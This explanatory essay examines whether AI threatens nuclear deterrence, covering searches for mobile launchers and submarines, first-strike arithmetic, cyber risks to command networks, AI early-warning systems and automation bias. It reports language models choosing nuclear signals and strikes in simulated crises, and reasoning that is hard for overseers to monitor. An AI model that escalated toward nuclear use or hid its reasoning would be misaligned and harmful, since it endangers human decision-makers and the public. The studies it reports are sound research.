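Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think that nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. But Winter-Levy accepts much of this history in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones, and they had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. He thinks the US Navy tracked them well at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, but never well enough to destroy the whole force at once.

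Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises Long and Green's research but expects critics to object to how often they use words such as "likely" and "could have". Long and Green warn readers not to confuse their claims with stronger ones. Their history shows that the United States could often find Soviet submarines, but this falls far short of finding all of them at a given time.

The 1991 Gulf War was a good test on land. American and allied aircraft spent weeks hunting the trucks from which Iraq fired Scud missiles, but the US Air Force's later survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any of the trucks. Long and Green trace the efforts to do better, which included drones and satellites that pick up radio signals.

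Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is undermining both of the main ways to protect a nuclear arsenal. Accurate missiles threaten weapons in hardened silos, and better remote sensing threatens weapons that depend on hiding. In an earlier article, *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons*, they wrote that Russia, China and Pakistan could achieve similar accuracy because it depends on widely available technology.

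Accuracy matters so much because the distance at which an explosion can destroy a silo grows only with the cube root of its power. A missile that lands ten times closer can destroy the same silo with a warhead a thousandth as powerful. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, think navigation with quantum sensors will probably become practical within 10 to 20 years. If engineers can fit it to missiles, the missiles could typically miss by a few metres instead of about 100.

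They estimate that an attack on American missile silos would kill 1 to 7 million people with today's warheads, mostly through fallout, but only 10,000 to 40,000 with the much weaker ones. A leader might find an attack with the weaker warheads easier to contemplate. But destroying bomber bases and buried command posts would still require powerful warheads, so an attack on the whole American force would kill several million people.

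Silos do not move, so as weapons become more accurate, deterrence depends more on forces that an attacker must first find. Specialists disagree about how governments should respond. Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. Ross recommends restraint and reassurance, because major powers that feel exposed will build more weapons.

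### Finding a missile on a truck

AI will probably help an attacker most against mobile launchers. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, according to Winter-Levy. Developers can train a program to recognize the launchers from above using photographs, which are easy to get because China drives the launchers through Beijing in parades. Fetter and Sankaran describe an American research effort, which Reuters reported in 2018, to spot preparations for a missile launch in North Korea and elsewhere.

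The speed of image analysis matters because a launcher moves after a satellite sees it. On open ground, a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 11,000 square kilometres after an hour, but within only about 300 square kilometres after ten minutes. Most public studies assume that an attacker would bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads. A program that analyses an image in seconds could greatly reduce the number of warheads needed, but the truck could still move while the attacker's missiles are in flight.

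The attacker also needs enough images. Cameras in space cannot take images of the ground at night or through thick cloud, so they are useful over land only about 30 per cent of the time. Radar works at any hour and in almost any weather, but its coverage can also be limited. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office examined a plan for 21 radar satellites that would have cost between $66 billion and $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. The satellites could have produced detailed images of a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time.

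The Finnish company ICEYE now launches radar satellites that cost $5 million to $10 million each. That is at most a hundredth of the price of each extra satellite in the 2007 plan, but an ICEYE satellite also covers only about a hundredth as much ground, so on these figures the saving per square kilometre is modest. A government can, however, buy small satellites gradually and replace any it loses. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface continuously.

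Recognizing a launcher is another problem. Suppose a program mistakes only one ordinary vehicle in 10,000 for a missile launcher. In a country with a million ordinary vehicles for each launcher, it would still report about 100 false targets for every real one. A second sensor could eliminate most of these if it made different mistakes from the first. But a good decoy imitates a launcher's shape, heat and radio signals, so it might fool both.

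A defender can also make the real launcher look like an ordinary vehicle. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher resembled a common articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran say that even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads.

AI may also help the side that is hiding. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that states could use AI to plan better deceptions to offset the gains from better surveillance, as Lalwani explained to 80,000 Hours. For example, a missile unit could use generative AI to produce fake radio traffic and broadcast it from hundreds of cheap transmitters for each real one. Geist also thinks that some of the search problems may be too hard for any computer to solve, but Winter-Levy is not sure he would make so strong a claim.

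A defender could exploit a weakness in image-recognition programs. Researchers have found that changes too small for a person to notice can make a program misclassify an image, and that a change designed to fool one program often fools others. A defender might therefore fool the attacker's software without obtaining a copy of it. But most of this research is civilian, and attackers can look for ways around each trick, so neither side can be sure of winning.

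Recognition software can also fail without any deception. The US Air Force trained an experimental program on images of a single missile seen at an angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its own estimate was 90 per cent. A government that relied on a similarly inflated estimate before a first strike might not discover the mistake until the other side retaliated.

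Many countermeasures are much simpler. A country can hang nets over roads, build decoy trucks, drive its launchers faster or move them at night and under cloud. In a crisis it could attack the satellites. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's, which is one of Winter-Levy's better reasons for expecting mobile missiles to survive.

### Finding a submarine

Seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic waves, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Low-frequency sound can travel a long way, but the ocean distorts it and shipping adds noise. Modern submarines are also very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

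AI could combine evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, even when each piece is too faint to mean much alone. It could also steer underwater drones that search for months. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) suggests that large groups of satellites could find submarines, which underwater drones could then follow. He notes that a moving submarine can leave a wake on the surface, which radar satellites can detect in certain conditions.

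According to Fetter and Sankaran, a shallow, fast-moving submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres. A radar satellite might detect these if its operators already knew where to look, but its images are about ten times coarser when it scans a large area. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves. Missile submarines can patrol slowly and deep, so radar is unlikely to find them.

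Pimpale also proposes satellites that use lasers to detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface, even stationary ones. This would avoid the problem with wakes, but it requires clear weather, which an attacker could not count on over every submarine at once.

A submarine's steel hull also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance shrinks with the cube of the distance, so a sensor a thousand times more sensitive can detect a submarine only ten times further away. Present sensors have a range of a few hundred metres. Quantum sensors might extend it to several kilometres if engineers could filter out natural changes in the field.

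Fetter and Sankaran work out how many such sensors a search would need. American submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and still reach targets in Russia. A drone that flies at 120 kilometres an hour and detects submarines up to 5 kilometres away on either side covers 28,800 square kilometres a day. Scanning the whole area once a day would take about 10,000 drones in the air at all times, or 100,000 slower ones underwater.

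Even that would not be enough for an attack, because a submarine moving at 5 knots travels more than 200 kilometres in a day. The attacker would need to follow each submarine after finding it, while the crews released hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys. AI could steer the drones and interpret their readings, but they would still have to search the same area of ocean for the same weak magnetic field.

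The ocean protects some countries better than others. Russian and Chinese submarines generally operate closer to home, where their own navies can protect them but an enemy has less water to search. An attacker could also put sensors in a narrow passage, such as the Luzon Strait between Taiwan and the Philippines, and try to follow submarines from there. Britain usually has only one missile submarine on patrol, so an enemy would need to find only that one before attacking the rest in port.

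Tom Stefanick, whose research Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. The calculations support his forecast strongly for American submarines, which have the most room to hide, but less strongly for countries with fewer submarines or less access to the open ocean.

### Why destroying most of them is not enough

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 97 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5 per cent. To raise that to 90 per cent, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9 per cent against each launcher.

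| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 5 | 0.6 per cent |
| 97 per cent | 3 | 5 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 1 | 37 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.1 | 90 per cent |

Extra warheads can compensate for unreliable missiles. If one warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a launcher at a known location, three have a 99.9 per cent chance, provided their failures are independent. But extra warheads do not help against a launcher that the attacker has not found.

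Missile defence could make up part of the difference. Suppose the attacker has a 97 per cent chance of destroying each launcher and shoots down half of the missiles that the surviving launchers fire. If each launcher has one missile with one warhead, the chance that no warhead gets through rises from 5 per cent without defences to about 22 per cent. If the attacker shoots down nine in ten, the chance is about 74 per cent. A defence that a full attack would overwhelm might therefore be able to handle the missiles left after a first strike, which is why Pimpale includes tens of thousands of interceptors in space among the things an attacker might build.

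Real missiles can carry several warheads as well as decoys, which usually cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. AI might learn to tell warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data about the decoys, which other countries have strong reasons to hide or falsify. Winter-Levy cites a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

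Some strategists think an attacker can gain a lot without destroying all of the enemy's nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy writes that academics and the US government have long disagreed about this. Academics mostly hold that a few surviving missiles are enough to deter, while the government has tried to limit the damage an enemy could do. For supporters of damage limitation, losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If they are right, AI could change a crisis well before it made a perfect first strike possible, by making American threats to escalate more believable.

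### Failures that affect every weapon at once

These calculations assume that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others, but all 100 may depend on the same communications. If a cyberattack had a one-in-five chance of permanently stopping every launch order, the chance of no retaliation would rise from about 5 per cent to about 24 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), even if the attacker were no better at finding launchers. If the attack also stopped orders to submarines and bombers, it could disable the entire force.

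A single failure that affects the attacks on every launcher can also ruin the attacker's plan. Suppose the attacker has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, but there is a one-in-ten chance that a decoy makes the search software useless. The chance of destroying every launcher falls from 90 per cent to about 81 per cent at best. The chance of complete success cannot exceed the chance that the method works at all, however high the success rate against each launcher. Nobody can test the complete method on the enemy's forces without starting a war. Lalwani doubts that a president would fully trust an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

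Command networks have weaknesses. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the Pentagon discovered an electronic back door in the 1990s that outsiders could have used to send launch orders to American missile submarines. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that more accurate weapons and better sensors have made command systems especially vulnerable. Pimpale adds that AI can find software vulnerabilities, citing Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, as evidence. He thinks a hacker is unlikely to disable a warning system outright but might delay it or make officers trust it less.

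The war in Ukraine suggests some limits to cyberattacks. Just before the 2022 invasion, Russian hackers disabled modems that connected Ukraine to the Viasat satellite network, but Ukrainian forces still organized a strong defence. Hackers have since made more than 100 attacks on satellite systems in that war, none of them as sophisticated. Fetter and Sankaran infer that such attacks may work best once, when nobody expects them. A nuclear command network would probably be harder to disable than a commercial one, and the attacker could not rehearse on it without risking discovery.

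Countries also prepare for the loss of their leaders and communications. The American command network includes more than 150 systems, and some countries have bunkers up to 700 metres underground. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Russia's Perimeter system serves a similar purpose. A successful cyberattack is therefore more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it, although Winter-Levy points out that a delay could give the attacker time to find more weapons.

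Merely looking for weaknesses in a command network can be dangerous. If a government discovers foreign spies in its network during a crisis, it may not be able to tell whether they are collecting information or preparing an attack.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in June 2025

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched more than 100 small drones at several Russian air bases from lorries parked nearby. Its agents had smuggled the drones into Russia. One of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Some of the aircraft the drones hit were bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10.

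The raid showed that a country without nuclear weapons could destroy part of a nuclear power's arsenal cheaply, with conventional explosives and without warning. It also gave some support to worries about small drones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has predicted that superintelligent AI could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones (cited in Goldstein and Salib, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, 2025).

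But the bombers stood in the open at well-known bases, where satellites could photograph them, so the Ukrainians did not have to find hidden weapons. Ukrainian officials said that AI guided some of the drones after they lost radio contact, but this helped the drones reach the bombers rather than locate them. The operation took about 18 months to prepare, and most of Russia's bombers survived. Ukraine was trying to stop the bombers from firing conventional missiles at its cities, and it did not attack Russia's missile submarines or mobile launchers.

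The raid is therefore good evidence that parked bombers are vulnerable, but not that AI can find submarines or mobile launchers. Winter-Levy even uses it to argue that deterrence is hard to defeat, because a country facing a perfect missile defence might instead smuggle in nuclear weapons, as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia.

### Whether a large lead in AI would be enough

Goldstein and Salib think Aschenbrenner could be right but are unsure. Nuclear weapons use fairly old and simple technology, and the weapons themselves are not connected to a network that a hacker could enter. Even a very capable AI could only work with the sound that reaches it through the sea. They are more certain that, if he is right, the first country to develop such a system could become the only effective nuclear power and dictate terms to the rest.

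Pimpale makes a stronger case for pessimism, based mainly on cost. If an interceptor costs $10 million and an enemy missile costs $1 million, the attacker can outbuild the defender. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design and office work in the arms industry and cut the cost of military hardware tenfold. If an interceptor cost $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the defender could outbuild the attacker. A country with a large lead in AI might also build satellites, underwater drones and interceptors faster than its rival could respond.

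His own figures support a smaller reduction. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes up 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes mainly on building and launching rockets. Even if AI did all the research and development, administration and sales for nothing, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their present level. A tenfold reduction would require production to become much cheaper too.

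Pimpale replies that research and testing also account for most of the price of many components. A device that helps a satellite work out which way it is facing can cost more than $100,000, though its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. The point is reasonable, but one component does not show that whole weapons would become ten times cheaper. The comparison also assumes that the rival needs expensive hardware too, when nets and decoy trucks may provide much of its concealment.

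Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the outcome depends on whether AI gives one side an advantage faster than the other can adapt. They think AI is unlikely to make a complete first strike possible, but they do not rule out temporary periods of vulnerability. These would be more likely if AI systems went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. Even then, the military would need time to test the new methods and plan an attack. Political leaders would also have to be willing to order it, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it was the only country with the bomb.

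A rival would notice thousands of new satellites or underwater drones and could start to respond while they were still being built, but it might not notice better software for analysing images the attacker already collects. This software would be the easiest advance to hide, and it would help most against mobile launchers, not submarines. A country like North Korea might be most at risk, because it has a small territory, relies heavily on mobile missiles and has no proven fleet of missile submarines.

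Countries may react to the fear of a disarming strike long before anyone can carry one out. Pimpale, Goldstein and Salib, and Winter-Levy all expect this, although they disagree about how capable AI will become. A worried government might build more warheads, let more officers order a launch, or rely more on launch on warning. Goldstein and Salib imagine a system that fires automatically unless someone regularly cancels the order.

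Other responses carry less risk of a mistaken launch. More decoys, quieter submarines and better-protected communications make a first strike harder without leaving leaders less time to decide. Winter-Levy and Lalwani recommend that governments check their command systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit. They also advise officials to be careful about describing AI as a race for a decisive weapon, because rivals may believe them and expand their nuclear forces.

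## AI that its users cannot fully check, from 2018

A country whose missiles would survive an attack can wait when a warning comes in, but its officers still have to decide whether to believe the warning. Computers have helped them decide since the 1960s. In 2018 the United States announced plans to modernize its nuclear command system. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the question now is how much AI to build into it. AI could make false alarms rarer, but it could also give officers conclusions they cannot check, and nobody can test it against a real attack.

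*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) acknowledges that there is very little public evidence of how armed forces will use AI in nuclear systems. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Most of the debate is therefore about the warnings and advice that reach those humans.

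### Written rules and learned patterns

Older automation follows rules that people wrote. A simple warning program might raise an alarm if a satellite detects a heat source that stays above a certain brightness for a certain number of seconds and moves like a missile. If the alarm is false, an engineer can trace the program's steps and find the one that went wrong. Neither the Soviet system that Stanislav Petrov overruled in 1983 nor Perimeter used machine learning.

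In machine learning, engineers train a model on examples of launches and of other things that look like launches, instead of writing a rule. The trained model then estimates from new sensor data how likely a launch is. It may do this better than the written rule, but it calculates its answer using thousands or millions of weights, and an engineer usually cannot identify one of them as the mistake.

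This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. The system that reported a false attack in November 1979 used no machine learning, yet four months of tests failed to reproduce the fault. In June 1980, however, engineers traced false missile warnings to one chip and could explain exactly how it had produced them. A learned model might make a similar error even if none of its parts were broken.

### Why an AI warning is hard to check

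No country has suffered a nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to train an AI warning system partly on simulations. Horowitz thinks this makes hidden flaws more likely. Data on launches is less scarce than data on attacks, because countries often test missiles and satellites record the heat of their engines. Agahi describes how a program could compare a suspected launch with those recordings. But the recordings do not show what a large attack would look like to sensors that an enemy had jammed or damaged. The simulation's designers have to guess, and the model will learn their guesses. If every simulated attack begins with hundreds of missiles, for example, the model may learn to dismiss a real attack that begins with five.

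Unfamiliar conditions can also cause errors, as they did in the US Air Force's test of missile-recognition software. An officer who sees "90 per cent" on a screen needs to know whether the current situation resembles the training data, which the number does not show.

An enemy may create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. It could feed false signals to the sensors, break into the software, or tamper with the training data. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that engineers have made much less progress in protecting AI from deception than in making it more capable. A third party might also deceive a warning system to start a war between two nuclear powers.

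Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write out reasons for their answers, and developers often read these to look for mistakes or bad intentions. But a model's explanation can be plausible without matching the calculation that produced its answer. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced model at the time, was harder to monitor. If a model's own developers have trouble following its reasoning, an officer with four minutes is unlikely to do better.

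### How much an alarm should change a leader's mind

Most alarms from even a very good warning system can be false, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about once in 27 years. Over 100 million such days, it would detect 99 of about 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of its alarms (99 out of roughly 10,100) would be real.

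Now suppose a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in 1,000 a day. Over 100,000 such days there would again be about 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, but only about 10 false alarms. An alarm from the same system would now mean about a 91 per cent chance of an attack.

If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, the figures would change as follows.

| Chance of attack that day | One false alarm in 10,000 days | One false alarm in 100,000 days |
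|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91 per cent | 99 per cent |

Raising the detection rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent instead would hardly change how likely an alarm is to be real. On an ordinary day, even the improved system's alarms would be false about ten times in eleven, so officers should still doubt them. But the system would raise a false alarm only about once in 270 years, so most officers would never have seen it make a mistake.

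The crisis figures depend heavily on the chance of an attack before any alarm, which no sensor can provide and leaders have to judge from politics and intelligence. If that chance is one in 10,000, not one in 1,000, an alarm from the original system means about a 50 per cent chance of an attack rather than 91 per cent. False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, as forces move around and each side interferes with the other's sensors. If they became ten times more common, the 91 per cent figure would also fall to about 50.

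Real systems have been much less reliable than either of these. The United States held five threat assessment conferences between October 1979 and June 1980, about one every 50 days, all for false alarms. At that rate, the chance that an alarm in a crisis was real would have been only about 5 per cent.

It would also be hard to prove that a new system was as good as its makers claimed. To be 95 per cent confident that it raised fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 days, engineers would need about 30,000 days of data without a false alarm, or roughly 82 years. They could test it faster by running the software on old recordings from many sensors, but those recordings might not include the conditions that would cause a new failure. The designers of the Soviet warning satellites had apparently not prepared for the sunlight that triggered a false alarm in 1983.

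### How AI could reduce false alarms

Several American projects aim to make warnings more reliable. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to determine whether the object is a missile. Other software could look for odd sensor readings that suggest a fault. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for a system that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

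Some past false alarms could have been prevented without AI. NORAD dealt with the faulty chip of 1980 by changing the message it sent to other command posts. Machine learning would probably help more with natural signals that resemble missiles, such as reflections from clouds, once engineers had enough examples. People also make mistakes when they are tired, angry or badly trained, and Horowitz argues that relying on them less could improve performance.

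AI could also give leaders more time. In Bruce Blair's timeline of an American launch decision, a satellite detects the missiles after one minute and the warning teams report their assessment after four. If software made that assessment instantly and nobody checked it, the president would have about ten minutes to decide instead of seven. The teams currently use those three minutes to look for errors, so a faster system helps only if leaders use at least some of the extra time for checking.

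Combining data has a similar drawback. In November 1979 officers quickly dismissed a false attack warning because the radars showed nothing. If a program had merged all the data into a single estimate, they might not have noticed that the radars disagreed with the computer. Designers can avoid this by showing officers each sensor's readings next to the combined result.

A government also has to choose between more false alarms and more missed attacks. Suppose it adjusts its system to give a tenth as many false alarms, but the system then detects only 90 per cent of attacks. In a crisis, an alarm would still mean about a 99 per cent chance of an attack. A country with submarines at sea can accept those settings because it could retaliate even after an undetected attack. But a country that depends on launching its missiles before the warheads land would lose them in one attack out of ten. The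 same software is therefore safer when used by a country that does not need to react quickly.

After detecting a launch, a country must also decide whether it is a threat. Agahi notes that this requires an understanding of politics and military events that an AI system may lack. In 1995, Russian radars correctly detected a rocket, but their crews did not know that Norway had announced the launch.

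### When people trust a machine too much

Keeping a human in charge helps only if that person is willing and able to disagree with the machine. In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied this by giving some people a very reliable but imperfect computer aid for a monitoring task. Horowitz quotes their finding that people without the aid did better than people with it. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its advice when it was wrong, even though other instruments that were always right contradicted it.

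Soldiers have made similar mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews relied on a system that wrongly identified friendly aircraft as threats, and fired on them.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how automation bias varies with knowledge of AI. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, and levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz compares this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

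The result suggests that training could help, but the participants were members of the public who faced no real danger. Warning officers have much more practice and much more at stake. A system that is almost never wrong also gives them very few chances to learn when to distrust it. Even a recent failure may not teach them this, since Strategic Air Command reacted again when the false missiles of June 1980 appeared a second time.

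Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI systems that advise leaders could also overwhelm them with information in a crisis and worsen their existing blind spots.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested what language models do when they play national leaders. Simulations at Stanford in 2024 used early versions of ChatGPT and Claude and Meta's Llama-2 Chat, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Jensen and colleagues summarize two papers from that year. Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated conflicts between invented countries, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between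 the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but the game had no nuclear options.

The best-known study since then is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play, in pairs, the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match. They had 30 options, on a scale from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and cities. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear move with one up to three steps further up this scale, and only the side that made the move knew it was unintended.

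The paper gives a figure of 95 per cent for two different things. News reports often said that the models had taken nuclear action in 95 per cent of the games, but they disagreed about which action. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) used the figure for signals and threats, while Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* used it for nuclear strikes.

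| What happened | Share of the 21 games |
|---|---|
| At least one side made a nuclear signal, such as an alert or a hint | 100 per cent |
| Both sides made one | 95 per cent |
| At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 95 per cent |
| At least one side reached the level of threatening cities | 76 per cent |

In both cases, 95 per cent means 20 games out of 21. Tactical use means a strike on a military target, not the destruction of a country. In the one game without tactical use, GPT-5.2 played against itself and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

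Even the figure for tactical use may overstate how often a model deliberately fired a weapon. It covers every move at or above a limited nuclear strike, including two higher options that only threaten to attack cities. Payne notes three cases in which a side made such a threat when no one had used a nuclear weapon. The figure probably also includes accidental moves, since his count of full-scale nuclear wars does. Two of those three wars happened because the simulation escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2, and Gemini deliberately chose the other.

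GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. With a deadline, its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75 per cent. Someone who had tested it only in games without a deadline would have thought it cautious. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing.

The game itself encouraged some of this behaviour. In one scenario, the models read that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". In another, the side holding more territory on the last turn won everything. The scoring rules also made threats against cities much less effective until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Payne did not compare otherwise identical scenarios with and without deadlines, so differences between the stories may explain part of the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour.

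Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used a simpler test on a much larger scale. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 questions. They asked each of eight models every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In questions about escalation, the models could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

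Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were more common. The share of answers that chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. This share averaged 31 per cent across the models when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. The difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear policies rather than bias.

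The least reassuring result is that the models often changed their answers. They gave the same answer in all five attempts on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asked only once would not see that the answer could change. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

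The contrast between 95 per cent and under 2 per cent is smaller than it looks, because the first is a share of games and the second is a share of answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 choices between them. If each choice had a 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include at least one nuclear use (1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 0.47). The deadlines, the scoring and the chance to respond to the other side's moves may account for much of the remaining difference. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed countries and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate.

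### What these games cannot show about states

None of this shows how likely a real government is to start a nuclear war. The models had no citizens to protect and no generals who might refuse an order, and they could not be killed. Payne suggests they may lack the fear that made Kennedy and Khrushchev careful in 1962. Neither his study nor the benchmark tested human leaders or experts under the same rules, so it is unclear whether people would have done better.

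Governments also have strong reasons not to let a model make the decision. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgment to hand over the most important choice of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less likely to. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This evidence is useful, but the most sensitive projects would probably not appear in published requests.

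The games are more relevant to AI that gives advice. An officer might ask a language model to summarize a crisis or draft a list of options, and the president might then see only the options on that list. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model that often includes nuclear threats could make them seem normal. Whether this happens depends on how staffs use the advice, which a game between models does not measure.

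Military planners could also treat the games as evidence about foreign governments. In some wargames a language model plays the enemy and decides the outcome of each move, so its assumptions can shape both. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no such game should influence policy without a documented safety case that others can check. He thinks the proper use of open-ended games for now is to find faults in the models. Payne is more hopeful that models could help explore crises, but only after researchers have compared the models' reasoning with people's.

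### Trust in AI and confidence in retaliation

The danger of AI advice depends partly on how much people trust it, which Horowitz expects to change over time. When a technology is new, people often overestimate it and fail to look for errors. After disappointments or accidents, they may trust it too little, even as it improves. With enough experience, their expectations should come to match its performance.

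Too little trust can also do harm. During the American Civil War, Union generals were slow to adopt repeating rifles that were already good enough to use, which probably hurt their army's performance. A warning officer who distrusted a reliable AI system might ignore its correct report that an alarm was false. But Horowitz also thinks that slightly too much doubt about attack warnings could help protect against automation bias. He presents the cycle as a simplified model, and some technologies do not follow it.

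The last part of the cycle seems especially doubtful for nuclear warning. People learn how far to trust a map on their phone because they soon find out when it is wrong. Officers can likewise learn how often a warning system mistakes harmless events for missiles, but they cannot learn how well it detects a nuclear attack without experiencing one. Each major software update could also make some of their experience outdated.

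Horowitz argues that a country's willingness to take risks with AI will depend mainly on its confidence that it could retaliate after an attack. A country with secure forces gains little from a faster but less reliable system, while one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in minutes might accept the risk. He thinks this could explain why American officials have been wary of AI in nuclear systems, whereas President Vladimir Putin in 2018 described an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a large nuclear weapon. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted by automation. Authoritarian leaders might also want machines that cannot disobey them.

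The history of launch on warning supports this argument only in part. Hardened silos made McNamara less interested in early warning, but the United States later planned for launch on warning to save the missiles in those silos, even though its submarines could still retaliate. So a country with one secure force may still take risks with AI to protect another.

If Horowitz is broadly right, better surveillance could lead to worse warning systems. Countries such as North Korea have the most to fear from AI that finds mobile missiles, so they would have the strongest reason to adopt automated warning before anyone knew how reliable it was. They also have the fewest satellites and radars to check it with.

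## Cheap copying of AI models and the scarcity of chips, from 2022

Even a country as isolated as North Korea could get a capable AI model for free, because companies in several countries publish their models' weights. Controls on nuclear weapons relied on scarce material, so similar controls on AI need something equally scarce, and the usual candidate is chips. The United States began restricting exports of the most advanced chips to China in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

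### Making, copying and running a model

Making a leading model is very expensive. Developers train it for months on tens of thousands of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that the leading AI companies spend most of their money on compute, far more than on researchers or data. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor.

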